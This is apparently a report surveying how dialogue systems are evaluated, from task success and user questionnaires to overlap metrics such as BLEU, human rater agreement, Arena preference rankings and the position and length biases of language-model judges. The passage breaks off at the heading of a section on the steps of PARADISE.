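# Intrinsic and Extrinsic Evaluation of Dialogue Systems

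## What the two kinds of evaluation measure

Researchers evaluate dialogue systems, which are programs that converse with people in text or speech, in two ways. Intrinsic evaluation judges the system's output itself, with a person or another program scoring the replies for qualities such as accuracy or fluency. Extrinsic evaluation measures the output's effect on something outside the system, such as whether a caller to a railway timetable service found the right train.

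Task-oriented systems help a user get something definite done, like booking a table, and the conversation ends when the user has succeeded or given up. Open-ended systems have no fixed goal, and the user may talk about anything. Some textbooks use "chatbot" only for open-ended systems, but *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues, 2023), a review of 122 studies, notes that most writers use the terms interchangeably. The difference matters for evaluation because an evaluator can check a train time against the timetable, but there is no comparable reference for a chat about someone's weekend.

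A traditional task-oriented system has three parts: one extracts the meaning of the user's message, a dialogue manager updates a record of the conversation and selects the next step, and the last puts that step into words. Many newer systems replace some or all of this with a large language model, a neural network that estimates how probable each next word (or piece of a word) is, given the words before it. Gârbacea and Mei (2020), in *Neural Language Generation*, write the probability of a whole text as a product of such estimates:

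p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the network to make the example texts as probable as possible. In a dialogue, each probability is also conditioned on the conversation so far. This training objective does not depend on whether a reply helped anyone, although developers usually add further training on people's preferences.

### Two versions of a timetable service

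In *Metrics for evaluating dialogue strategies in a spoken language system*, Danieli and Gerbino (1995) compared two versions of a telephone service for Italian railway timetables at CSELT, a telecommunications laboratory in Turin. The versions differed only in their dialogue managers. Both used the same speech recogniser, whose word accuracy was only 52% in one trial and 60% in the next, and the same parser, which turned the recognised words into a meaning.

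The explicit version asked the caller to confirm each item with a yes-or-no question. When a caller asked to travel from Torino and the recogniser returned Trento, the system asked, "Do you want to go from Trento to Milano?" After a "no", it went through departure city, destination and time one by one. The implicit version included its guess in the next question. A caller who had said Milano was asked, "At which time do you want to leave from Merano to Roma?" and had to notice the mistake and object.

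Twenty paid recruits who had never used a computerised telephone service took part in the first trial, in March 1993. Fifteen members of the laboratory's staff took part in the second, two months later. Each participant made at least four calls, split between the two versions, using picture cards that specified the cities and the train details to find out.

| | Trial 1, explicit | Trial 1, implicit | Trial 2, explicit | Trial 2, implicit |
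|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that gave the caller the required information | 77.6% | 51.0% | 96.6% | 83.3% |
| Average number of turns | 20 | 11 | 21 | 11 |
| Average length of call | 5 min 15 s | 3 min 20 s | 5 min 9 s | 2 min 59 s |
| System replies that experts judged appropriate | 77.6% | 49.2% | 79.1% | 56.5% |

The bottom row is an intrinsic measure, for which experts read the logs and marked each reply as appropriate, inappropriate or ambiguous. The other rows measure outcomes of the same calls, and required callers who were trying to find a train. In both trials, the version with better marks from the experts also had the better success rate, but the other version did better on call length.

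Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *Evaluating Interactive Dialogue Systems*, used the comparison to show a gap in evaluation, since Danieli and Gerbino could not determine whether success or efficiency mattered more. Walker and colleagues addressed this with PARADISE, which weights such factors by how well they predict users' satisfaction. The paper describes the explicit version's dialogues as about twice as long, which is true in turns, but in minutes they were only 1.6 to 1.7 times as long. Some of the extra length also came from features unrelated to confirmation. The explicit version let callers ask about fares and sleeping cars, and it did not end the call when recognition went badly.

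How much the trade-off matters depends on what happens after a call fails. Suppose that callers who fail ring again, with the same chance of success each time. The expected total time is then the average call length divided by the success rate. In the first trial this is 6.8 minutes for the explicit version and 6.5 for the implicit one, and in the second it is 5.3 and 3.6. By this measure the implicit version is at least as good, and clearly better for the laboratory's staff. But the calculation assumes that callers know when they have failed, and someone who hangs up with the wrong departure time, unaware of the error, does not ring again.

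### Where the terms come from

The distinction goes back to work by Karen Sparck Jones and J. R. Galliers, who published the technical report *Evaluating natural language processing systems* (Galliers and Sparck Jones, 1993) and a book of the same name in 1996. The book defines intrinsic criteria as "those relating to a system's objective" and extrinsic criteria as "those relating to its function", meaning its role in relation to the purpose of its set-up (reprinted in *Coherent Approaches to Evaluation*, a workshop report on one of Sparck Jones's talks). A set-up is the system together with the people and circumstances around it. For a translation program, the quality of the translation is an intrinsic criterion, and the ease with which human editors can correct it is an extrinsic one.

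On this definition, the labels depend on what one is evaluating. If the subject is the whole translation set-up, including the editors, then how fast it produces finished translations is intrinsic, and the extrinsic question is whether those translations are useful to, for instance, someone scanning foreign literature. Sparck Jones (1994), in *Towards Better NLP System Evaluation*, describes an imaginary program that teaches architecture students to plan houses and answers their typed questions. She treats the program and students together as the subject and classes the students' speed of learning as intrinsic, because fast learning is the purpose of that set-up. Most later authors evaluate the program alone, which makes learning an extrinsic outcome, and the sections below do the same.

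She was concerned that researchers were neglecting the set-up. In *Automatic language and information processing* (2001), she criticised the large US government evaluation programmes for assuming that better performance on a subtask brings better performance on the whole task. One of her examples compares two short dialogues. In the first, the recogniser transcribes the user perfectly. In the second, it catches only part of the opening request, so the system asks a follow-up question. After the same number of turns, both systems hold the same information. The second dialogue scores worse on transcription errors, but the difference doesn't matter to the user.

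### Four kinds of measure, and the place of the user's opinion

Belz and Hastie (2014), in *Comparative evaluation and shared tasks for NLG in interactive systems*, refined the division for natural language generation (NLG), the production of text by computer. The same two researchers lay out the scheme in a table in *A Comparative Evaluation Methodology for NLG in Interactive Systems* (2014). They split each side in two:

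- Output quality (intrinsic): how closely the text resembles a reference text, meaning a response that a person wrote, or how well it meets criteria such as fluency.
- User like (intrinsic): what users think of the system, usually on a rating scale.
- User task success (extrinsic): what the user gains, such as a correct decision or better comprehension.
- System purpose success (extrinsic): whether the system achieves what its makers built it to do.

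The last two can differ when the user's task is only a means to the maker's goal. STOP, a system in the table, wrote personalised letters to persuade smokers to quit, and a smoker could understand the whole letter and still keep smoking. A system's purpose can also change how a measure is classified. In GIVE, a shared competition, programs guided players through a treasure hunt in a virtual world. The organisers recorded how many players found the trophy and then asked them 22 questions, some about enjoyment. Hastie and Belz remark that if the game's purpose were entertainment, some of those ratings would count as purpose success.

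Braggaar and colleagues divide the measures differently in their review, which concentrates on task-oriented systems that converse in text, with customer service in mind. Their intrinsic measures cover how the system handles the user's message, how it words its replies, and its performance and efficiency. Their "system in context" measures cover task success, usability and user experience. They therefore group the user's opinion, which Belz and Hastie class as intrinsic, with task success. This grouping suits customer service, because people who have had a bad conversation with a chatbot tend to blame the company.

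Users' reports about a system can reasonably be classed as either intrinsic or extrinsic. A user who rates a reply as clear is judging the output, much as an expert reading the log would. But a user who reports being satisfied, or having found what they wanted, is describing an effect the conversation had on them, and evaluators can collect that only by letting people use the system. For this second reason, this report classes what users say about a system they have used as user experience, which it counts as extrinsic. It counts ratings by people who only read a transcript as intrinsic. Braggaar and colleagues would class time and turns as efficiency, an intrinsic measure, but this report counts them as task performance whenever a user spends them on a task.

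User experience and task performance should be reported separately because they can diverge in a single experiment. In *Evaluation of NLG in an end-to-end Spoken dialogue system*, Hastie, Cuayáhuitl and colleagues had 72 people make 664 calls to a system that recommended restaurants in San Francisco. The system had two versions, which differed only in whether the component that words the sentences was trained on examples labelled by hand or automatically. An annotator checked whether each caller had received a restaurant that matched the request, along with the other details they had asked for. By this measure, the two versions had nearly equal success rates, at 60.8% and 61.2%. Callers reported success in 94.8% of calls with the first version and 89.6% with the second, a statistically significant difference. They seem to have ticked "yes" whenever they heard about any restaurant. Only one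 annotator checked the calls, but ordinary mistakes cannot explain a gap of about thirty points between reported and actual success.

### Constructs, measures and components

"Success" in that experiment was one idea measured in two ways. Psychologists call such an idea a construct, meaning something they want to know about but can't observe directly, such as satisfaction or usability. Operationalising a construct means defining it so that it can be measured. Any one measure captures only part of a construct, and several together may still miss some of it. Braggaar and colleagues found a wide variety of constructs and methods in the 122 studies, and often no clear account of how the researchers had got from construct to method.

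Sparck Jones divides the step further into a criterion, a measure and a method. If the criterion is translation quality, the measure might be the proportion of sentences that an editor has to change, and the method covers which texts to sample and how to average the results. Evaluators can differ at any of these levels. For example, two teams may both report "task success" when one checked the answers against a scenario card and the other asked the users. Experimenters know the user's goal in the laboratory because they set it, but Walker and colleagues point out that with real callers, someone has to judge what the caller wanted before judging whether they got it.

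Evaluators can also choose whether to test a component or the whole system. Resnik and Lin (2010), in *Evaluation of NLP Systems*, call a component test "extrinsic" when it compares a larger application's results with and without the component, or with a rival in its place. Their example is a grammatical analyser inside a search engine. Evaluators can run this test without users by comparing the engine's answers with a list of correct ones. The test is then extrinsic for the analyser but intrinsic for the search engine.

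The two experiments above show why the level of evaluation matters. Danieli and Gerbino reported one word accuracy figure in each trial because both versions of the service shared a recogniser, so that figure could not reflect a difference of 27 percentage points in successful calls. In the restaurant study, when the two wording components were first tested on their own, raters perceived no difference in how understandable, natural or well phrased the sentences were. But callers using the working system rated one version's presentation of information higher (4.56 against 4.31 on a six-point scale). Testing isolated sentences could not have revealed that one component sometimes described a restaurant as a "well-established neighbourhood favourite", a phrase from its training texts, with nothing in the database to support it.

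### How often researchers measure use

*A Snapshot of NLG Evaluation Practices 2005* (Gkatzia and Mahamood, 2015) gives the most direct count of the two kinds of evaluation. It sorts 79 papers on complete text-generation systems, which include dialogue systems, into Belz and Hastie's four categories. Fifty-nine papers had only intrinsic evaluation, twelve had only extrinsic, and eight had both. Hastie and colleagues cite this survey as showing that only 15% of papers include some type of extrinsic evaluation, but 15% is the share with extrinsic evaluation alone. With the eight papers that had both, the share is 20 of 79, or about 25%. These figures follow the older convention of treating users' opinions as intrinsic, so they count only measures of task and purpose success as extrinsic. Task-success measures appeared in 24% of the papers from 2005 to 2008 and in under 7% of those from 2012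 onwards, but with 25 and 30 papers in the two groups, the fall was not statistically significant.

Newer surveys are larger but sort the papers differently. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (Schmidtova et al., 2024) examined 102 papers and found automatic metrics in 98 and any human evaluation in 59. *What Are We Measuring in NLG* (Yang, Feldhus et al., 2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers published between 2020 and 2025, about a quarter of them on dialogue, with samples checked by hand. Automatic metrics appeared in about 95% of papers throughout that period. Model judges, which are language models prompted to score other systems' output, rose from under 1% of papers before 2023 to 46% in 2025, while human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. Neither survey gives a separate figure for studies of what people achieved with a system.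 Both count ratings by people who had no use for the texts as human evaluation, so at most 43% of the 2025 papers, and probably fewer, included extrinsic evaluation with people.

The best available evidence about real use, as opposed to laboratory tasks, is expert judgement. Reiter (2026), who has worked in the field since 1990, surveys its literature in *NLG Evaluation* and finds very little evaluation of real-world impact. He means studies of how a deployed system changes an outcome that somebody already tracks. Randomised trials are very rare in that literature, and the good ones now tend to come from other fields, especially medicine.

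Researchers give several reasons for choosing intrinsic over extrinsic evaluation, starting with money and time. Gkatzia and Mahamood cite a cost of £75,000 over 20 months for the STOP evaluation, and about £20,000 over six months for each of two others. Hastie and colleagues add that each data point costs more in an extrinsic evaluation, because a participant has to finish a whole conversation, while a rater only has to read a sentence. Intrinsic scores are also easier to compare across projects. Two teams can compare fluency ratings from different domains, but not the rate at which callers find trains with the rate at which smokers quit. Some systems also have no user task to measure. Gkatzia and Mahamood give commercial weather forecasts as an example, which is debatable, since people do make decisions based on forecasts.

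Reiter puts more weight on the habits of the research community. Many researchers feel pressure to publish many papers, and reviewers often care little about whether a metric is valid or an experiment rigorous, so a team that spends a year and a half on one trial gets little credit for the extra effort.

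## Scores given to the responses themselves

Researchers can score a system's replies without a user or a task. They take conversations that stop just before the system's turn, let the system reply, and grade the reply with a formula, a panel of readers or another language model. How far the grade can be trusted depends on what researchers have checked it against, which has mostly been other people's opinions of the same text.

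### Overlap with a reference text

A formula needs something to compare the reply with, usually a reference text such as the reply a person gave at the same point in the conversation. The best-known formula, BLEU, comes from machine translation, where Kishore Papineni and colleagues introduced it in 2002. It counts the n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that the two texts share. For each n from one to four, the precision is

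Pₙ = (n-grams in the reply that also occur in the reference) / (all n-grams in the reply)

An n-gram that the reply repeats counts only as often as it occurs in the reference, so a system gains nothing by writing "at at at at". BLEU is the geometric mean of the four precisions, multiplied by a brevity penalty b:

BLEU = b × (P₁ × P₂ × P₃ × P₄)^(1/4)

BLEU's brevity penalty is 1 when the reply is at least as long as the reference. For a shorter reply it is e^(1 − r/c), where r and c are the numbers of words in the reference and the reply. Without it, a system could score well with a few words that almost every reference contains.

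Suppose a caller to a timetable service asks about an evening train, and the reference answer is "the train leaves at eight from platform two". One system answers "the train leaves at nine from platform two", and a caller who believes it will miss the train. Another answers "it departs at 20:00, platform 2", which is right.

| Matching n-grams | "the train leaves at nine from platform two" | "it departs at 20:00, platform 2" |
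|---|---|---|
| Single words | 7 of 8 | 2 of 6 |
| Runs of two | 5 of 7 | 0 of 5 |
| Runs of three | 3 of 6 | 0 of 4 |
| Runs of four | 1 of 5 | 0 of 3 |
| BLEU | 0.5 | 0 |

The four fractions for the wrong reply multiply to 1/16, whose fourth root is 0.5. The correct reply shares only "at" and "platform" with the reference, and no two consecutive words, so three of its precisions are zero and the product is zero too.

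Researchers avoid such zeros by adding a small constant (smoothing) or by pooling the counts over a whole test set before calculating the score, as BLEU normally does. Pooling the counts for these two replies gives a score of 0.27, but a reader couldn't tell from that score that one reply would bring the caller to the station an hour late.

Related formulas use looser matching rules. METEOR also accepts synonyms and shared word stems, so "departs" could match "leaves". ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. Its score combines the share of the reply and the share of the reference that this sequence covers. The wrong reply scores 0.88 on ROUGE-L, and the correct one scores 0.29.

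Embedding scores compare the meanings of words instead of their spellings. An embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that represents a word. A program learns these vectors from the contexts in which words occur, so words with similar contexts have similar vectors. The simplest score averages the vectors of all the words in each text and takes the cosine of the angle between the two averages, which is 1 when they point the same way. Greedy matching pairs each word with the word in the other text whose vector is most similar. Newer scores such as BERTScore take their vectors from a language model, which adjusts each word's vector to the sentence around it. Any of these would probably give "20:00" some credit for resembling "eight". But "nine" resembles "eight" even more closely, because people use the two words in almost the same sentences, so the wrong reply would very likely still score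 higher.

BLEU scores had agreed well with human judgments of translations, so dialogue researchers adopted the metric. In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) tested whether the scores also agreed with human judgments of dialogue. They took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from a help channel for the Ubuntu operating system, and collected five replies to each: one written by a person, one picked at random, and one from each of three systems of the time. Volunteers from a computer science department rated every reply from 1 to 5.

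On Twitter, the best score was BLEU with runs of at most two words. Its rank correlation with the readers' ratings was 0.36, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The embedding scores had correlations of 0.21 to 0.23. On the Ubuntu conversations, no score's correlation differed reliably from zero. The readers were consistent with each other. When the researchers split the readers at random into two groups, the groups' ratings correlated at about 0.95.

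The embedding scores separated the systems clearly and with narrow margins of error, so a researcher who had only the scores would not have noticed that an unsuitable reply could score well. When one Twitter user wrote of never having felt so sad, a reply containing "just so happy for you" received a high score, probably because "happy" has an embedding close to that of "welcome", a word in the reference reply.

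Liu and colleagues' evidence is a decade old and rests on 100 replies per domain, each with a single reference. They expected BLEU to do better where the meaning is fixed and only the wording varies, as in the last step of a traditional task-oriented system. Their test compared scores with people's opinions, whereas other researchers have compared overlap scores with how well people performed laboratory tasks using earlier systems.

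Researchers continued to use formulas such as BLEU for some time. In *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation*, Finch and Choi (2020) surveyed 20 papers on open-ended systems published since 2018 and found that 14 used BLEU and 18 used some kind of human evaluation. Model judges have since replaced some of the human evaluation.

### Why open-ended chat often has no other score

The Dialog System Technology Challenge is a series of competitions in which teams build systems on shared data. In one track of the seventh, systems read a Reddit conversation about a web page and wrote the next comment. Yoshino, Hori and colleagues (2019) explain in *Dialog System Technology Challenge 7* that, because the comments had no set goal, there was "no extrinsic way of measuring task success". The data were also old conversations between people, so no user could react to the system's comment.

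Without a task, researchers cannot measure task success, but they can still use other extrinsic measures, such as letting people chat with a system and then asking them about it. Only two papers in Finch and Choi's survey did this. Sixteen used what the survey calls static evaluation, in which raters see an excerpt where the system wrote only the last line. This takes less time and effort, but raters cannot see whether the system contradicts itself ten turns later.

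The organisers of the challenge also calculated BLEU, with five references for each conversation. The extra references cover more of the acceptable replies, but they also favoured a dummy system, included as a check, that always answered "I don't know what you mean." The dummy scored 2.87%, while the submitted systems scored between 1.01% and 1.83%. An n-gram counts if it matches any one of the references, and among five Reddit comments, one often contains "I don't know". With a single reference, almost all the systems beat the dummy. NIST, a variant of BLEU that gives more weight to informative n-grams, did not have this problem even with five references.

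The final ranking of the teams was based only on human ratings. In a sample of 1,000 conversations, three crowd workers rated each reply from 1 to 5 for relevance and interest. The dummy system averaged 2.60 for relevance and 2.32 for interest, the best system averaged 2.99 and 2.87, and comments written by people averaged 3.61 and 3.49.

In another track of the same challenge, systems received part of a conversation and had to pick the real next line from 100 candidates. On Ubuntu help conversations, the best system ranked the real line first 64.5% of the time. This task can be scored without human judgment, but it only tests whether a system can recognise a good line, not write one.

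### Ratings by people

Ratings from different studies are hard to compare, partly because researchers ask about different things. Finch and Choi found 21 differently named qualities in the papers they surveyed, 11 of which appeared in only one paper. Some names also had different meanings in different papers. "Consistency" could mean that a system did not contradict itself, but one team defined it as fluent and grammatical writing. Finch and Choi proposed reducing the list to eight: grammaticality, relevance, informativeness, emotional understanding, engagingness, consistency, proactivity and overall quality.

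Raters also differ from one another, and a plain percentage of agreement exaggerates how much they share, since two people who guessed would sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement pₒ with the agreement pₑ that would arise by chance, given how often each rater uses each label:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement between raters, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two raters each call 80 of 100 replies acceptable, and they give the same label to 80 of the 100. By chance they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the replies. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, which most researchers would call fair at best.

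In Liu and colleagues' study, the median kappa between two raters was about 0.55. In the Reddit track, a version of kappa for more than two raters was 0.39 for relevance and 0.38 for interest, even after the organisers had replaced spammers and merged the five-point scale into three points. Averaging hides much of this disagreement. The average scores from Liu and colleagues' two groups agreed almost perfectly because each group had about a dozen people, whose quirks cancelled out. With only three crowd workers per reply, each score is noisier, although an average over 1,000 conversations is steadier.

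Rater agreement, the usual check on human ratings, can show that people apply a word such as "relevant" in much the same way. It does not compare their ratings with any outside standard. Two readers who have no timetable and both find the nine o'clock reply clear and helpful will agree perfectly, even if the time is wrong.

The meaning of a score can also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) reports rising standards in human evaluation of language models. If that is right, a 4 out of 5 given today does not describe the same quality as a 4 given three years ago. Asking people which of two replies is better should avoid some of this problem, because a reader who has become stricter is stricter with both.

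### From votes to a ranking

The largest collection of such comparisons comes from Arena, a public website that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt and receives answers from two models that the platform picks and labels only as Model A and Model B. The visitor can continue the conversation before choosing one of the answers, calling a tie or marking both as bad. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes that people cast when they already know the names do not count towards the ranking.

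A vote of this kind falls between a judgement of text and a report of user experience. The voter chose the prompt and has used both systems, but is asked which text is better, not what they got done with it.

To turn votes into a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model one score and assumes that the difference between two scores determines how often one beats the other. On the scale familiar from chess ratings (Elo), the formula is

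P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the scores. A gap of 400 points therefore means odds of about ten to one, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes. Chess ratings change after each game, but Arena fits all the scores together, choosing those that make the whole record of votes most probable.

The score gaps between the top models are small. For the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's report on the ranking, listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1527 points, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 seventh with 1503 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 29th with 1482. By the formula, Gemini 4 Carbon should win 53% of its votes against Claude Fable 5.2 and 56% against Kimi K3.1 Pro, if a tie counts as half a win. The site cautions that the scores reflect preference, not ability, and that gaps within the margin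 of error are ties.

Giving each model a single score is a strong assumption. It implies that if A beats B with odds of 1.5 to 1 and B beats C with the same odds, then A beats C with odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time, even if no one has compared A and C. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* on 1.8 million Arena votes from 2023 and 2024, and found that it fails for closely related models. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, but the two models' results against the same other models implied 60.3%. The researchers explain this with choice theory. Two similar answers differ in only a few details, so the better one wins more reliably, while a choice between very different answers depends more on taste.

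Bakshi and colleagues correct for this and find that the ranking barely changes, so the uncorrected scores are adequate for a rough ranking. But when a company compares a new version of its system with a very similar older one, the uncorrected scores make the odds of one beating the other look too close to even.

Voters are also influenced by an answer's length and formatting, so Arena offers a style-controlled ranking that adds both to the Bradley-Terry formula. Wins that those features alone would predict then don't raise a model's score. Arena, then called LMArena, released the code as open source, with confidence intervals and an adjustment for models with few votes.

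Companies can influence the scores by choosing which ones to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) showed that Arena had let some providers, including Meta, Google and Amazon, privately test several versions of a model and submit only the score of the one they preferred. Each score depends partly on luck, and the highest of ten probably had more good luck than the rest. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, more than twice the gap between first and 29th place in November 2026. The effect also appeared on the real site, even with identical models. Arena still lets companies test unreleased models under codenames, and lists a model's score publicly only if the company releases it and the model meets Arena's requirements. According to its policy page, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena has publicly logged changes to its method since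 July 2025.

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), who built the site, compared its votes with expert raters' verdicts in *Chatbot Arena* and found good agreement. This rules out some worries, such as voters pressing buttons at random. But the experts, like the voters, were judging text. Other researchers have compared preferences with programmers' actual output in laboratory tasks with newer chatbots.

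### Language models as judges

Votes are slow to collect, so many researchers now ask a language model for the verdict. The judge model's prompt contains the conversation, the reply or replies, a rubric (a description of what to look for), and the required answer format, such as a single letter. A program then extracts the verdict from the model's output.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the formats that most later work uses when a language model judges responses. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it gives one answer a score. The judge can also receive a reference answer, which Zheng and colleagues recommend for questions with a definite solution. Pairwise comparison detects finer differences than single-answer grading, but the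 number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems.

In the timetable example, a model judge without a reference cannot check when the train leaves, and may well rate the fuller sentence higher despite its wrong time. With the reference in its prompt, a capable model can match "20:00" with "eight" and reject "nine", which no overlap score does. Zheng and colleagues measured a similar effect with mathematics questions. GPT-4, the strongest judge at the time, passed a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials, although it could solve some of the same problems when asked directly. The failures fell to 6 of 20 when it was prompted to reason step by step, and to 3 of 20 when it was given a reference solution.

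#### Order

A judge's verdict on two replies should not depend on their order. Researchers test this by running each comparison in both orders and counting how often the verdict changes. Zheng and colleagues used pairs of answers from a single model to the same question, including some pairs that even a person could not have ranked. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) used LLMBar, a set of answer pairs that tests whether judges notice which answer follows the instructions. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, used MT-Bench, whose labels are people's preferences, and JudgeBench, whose labels mark which answer is objectively correct.

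Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) deliberately made the task hard in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*. Their judges compared summaries of 200 newspaper articles, all of nearly equal length, and could not declare a tie.

| Study | What the judges compared | Verdicts that changed with the order |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Two answers from one model | 35% (GPT-4) to 75% (Claude-v1) |
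| *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* | Pairs from LLMBar | 12% to 15% (MiniMax models), 32% (Qwen3-1.7B) |
| Norman and colleagues | Pairs from MT-Bench and JudgeBench | Median of 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench |
| Zarei and colleagues | Summaries of equal length | 24% (GPT-OSS-120b) to 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1) |

Stronger models do better, but how close the replies are in quality seems to matter as much as the age of the judge. Zarei and colleagues suggest that when a judge finds little difference in quality, it chooses by position instead. This is awkward for developers, who most often want to compare two slightly different versions of their own system. Zarei and colleagues also found that the favoured position depends on the layout of the prompt. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article, whether that was the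 first or the second.

Zheng and colleagues' remedy is to run every comparison in both orders and count a win only when the same reply wins both times. Zarei and colleagues let the judges answer "Equal" and had them assess the summaries criterion by criterion and reflect before deciding. Together, these changes reduced the disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%.

Repeating a comparison is no substitute for swapping the order of the responses. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts when they reran the same comparisons (a reliability of 0.992 out of 1), but it also had the strongest position bias of the 21 judges. The share of wins for one position was 19 percentage points away from an even split.

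#### Length

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues padded answers that contained a list by adding a reworded copy of the same list. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 in 9%. Newer measurements differ on how much of this bias toward longer answers remains. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict for any of their 21 judges; the highest was 0.010. But in Zarei and colleagues' experiment, the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons when lengths were uncontrolled. When the researchers limited every summary to a tenth of its article's length, the slightly longer one still won 57%.

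The studies conflict partly because they measured different things. A longer summary may win because it contains more information, so a high win rate for long texts is not in itself a bias. Padding is a cleaner test because it adds length but no information. Using filler text, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* recorded a bias of 55% for the small Qwen3-1.7B and about 13% for the MiniMax models. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with people on the same pairs of replies, and ten of its twelve judges chose the longer reply more often than the people did. Norman and colleagues warn that their result holds for one rubric. The bias also differs between model families (*Judging the Judges*, 2026), so a correction that works for one company's judge may fail for another's.

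#### Family

A judge may also favour replies from its own family of models. Zheng and colleagues saw signs of this but had too little data to be sure. Mikhailov and colleagues compared judges' verdicts with those of people and of unrelated judges, and found the bias in nine of twelve pairings of a judge with a related model. Zarei and colleagues had one model both write summaries and judge them, and found no such preference overall. A team should probably check for this bias when the judge and one of the chatbots being compared come from the same company.

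### How well model judges agree with people

The case for using models as judges began with Zheng and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Strong judges now reach about 85% agreement on MT-Bench. Norman and colleagues argue that such percentages make the judges look better than they are, and report that 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48.

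Chance agreement explains only part of that drop. MT-Bench has three possible labels (first, second, tie), and Norman and colleagues put chance agreement at about a third, so 85% agreement would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78. The rest probably comes from ties. The 85% excludes every pair that people called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. If so, a kappa of 0.48 means that the judge and people agree on about 65% of all pairs, and much of their disagreement is about whether two answers differ at all.

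*PRIMEAPE* reports similar results on a wider range of material. Its 15 annotators compared 2,205 pairs of replies in seven languages, from English to Yoruba, and wrote a reason for each preference on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The best of the twelve judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the annotators on 68.8% of verdicts. A rule that always gives the most common label matched them on 66.0%, mainly because the annotators called most pairs equal on safety and truthfulness. On a measure that gives the rarer labels equal weight, the judge scored 49.4 out of 100 and the rule 28.3, so the judge detected some real differences but missed many. All twelve judges date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models may do better.

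Asking a judge to explain its verdicts did not reliably improve agreement. Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges could write explanations that supported their verdicts even when both the explanation and the verdict conflicted with what people preferred. A few sensible explanations are therefore weak evidence that a judge is sound.

A majority vote among several judges improves accuracy little if they make the same mistakes, as language models tend to do. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* models shared mistakes by letting some items be harder than others for every judge. With a correlation of 0.5 between the judges' errors, its formula puts the majority's accuracy at only 81.6%, which is hardly worth the extra cost. In *PRIMEAPE*, a vote among the top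 five judges did slightly worse than the best judge alone.

A judge's performance also depends on who supplied the labels. Zarei and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which model judges agreed with specialists on only about two thirds of tasks that needed expert knowledge. Each pair in JudgeBench has one correct and one incorrect answer, so its labels do not rely on opinion. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.875 there, compared with 0.489 when matching people's preferences on MT-Bench. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges at matching people's preferences, with a kappa of 0.465, but twentieth at finding the correct answer, with 0.283.

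## Questionnaires after a conversation and the PARADISE model

The simplest way to find out what users thought of a conversation is to give them a questionnaire when it ends. Unlike most of the raters in the previous section, they have used the system to get something done. Litman and Pan, in *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System* (1999), used a typical form to test TOOT, a telephone service for American train times. Each of their 20 participants made four calls. After each call they wrote down the train they had found and answered eight questions, each scored from 1 to 5:

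| Topic | What the user judged |
|---|---|
| Voice | Whether the system was easy to understand |
| Recognition | Whether it understood what the user said |
| Task ease | Whether the train was easy to find |
| Pace | Whether the conversation moved at a suitable speed |
| Expertise | Whether the user knew what they could say at each point |
| Response | How often the system was slow to reply |
| Expected behaviour | Whether it worked as the user expected |
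| Future use | Whether the user would call it regularly |

The user's satisfaction score is the sum of the answers and ranges from 8 to 40. The questions come from work on PARADISE, an evaluation method developed at AT&T, and researchers still reuse them. In *A Wizard of Oz Study Simulating API Usage Dialogues* (2021), programmers asked a "virtual assistant" that was secretly a person about an unfamiliar code library, then filled in a nine-question version. They rated mutual understanding at about 4 out of 5 but pace and speed of reply at about 2.8, because the person needed time to answer, and a single total would have hidden this difference.

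A total score also doesn't show why users rated a system as they did. Developers need to know this when they have to choose between a reliable system and a quick one, as with Danieli and Gerbino's two timetable services.

### The steps of PARADISE

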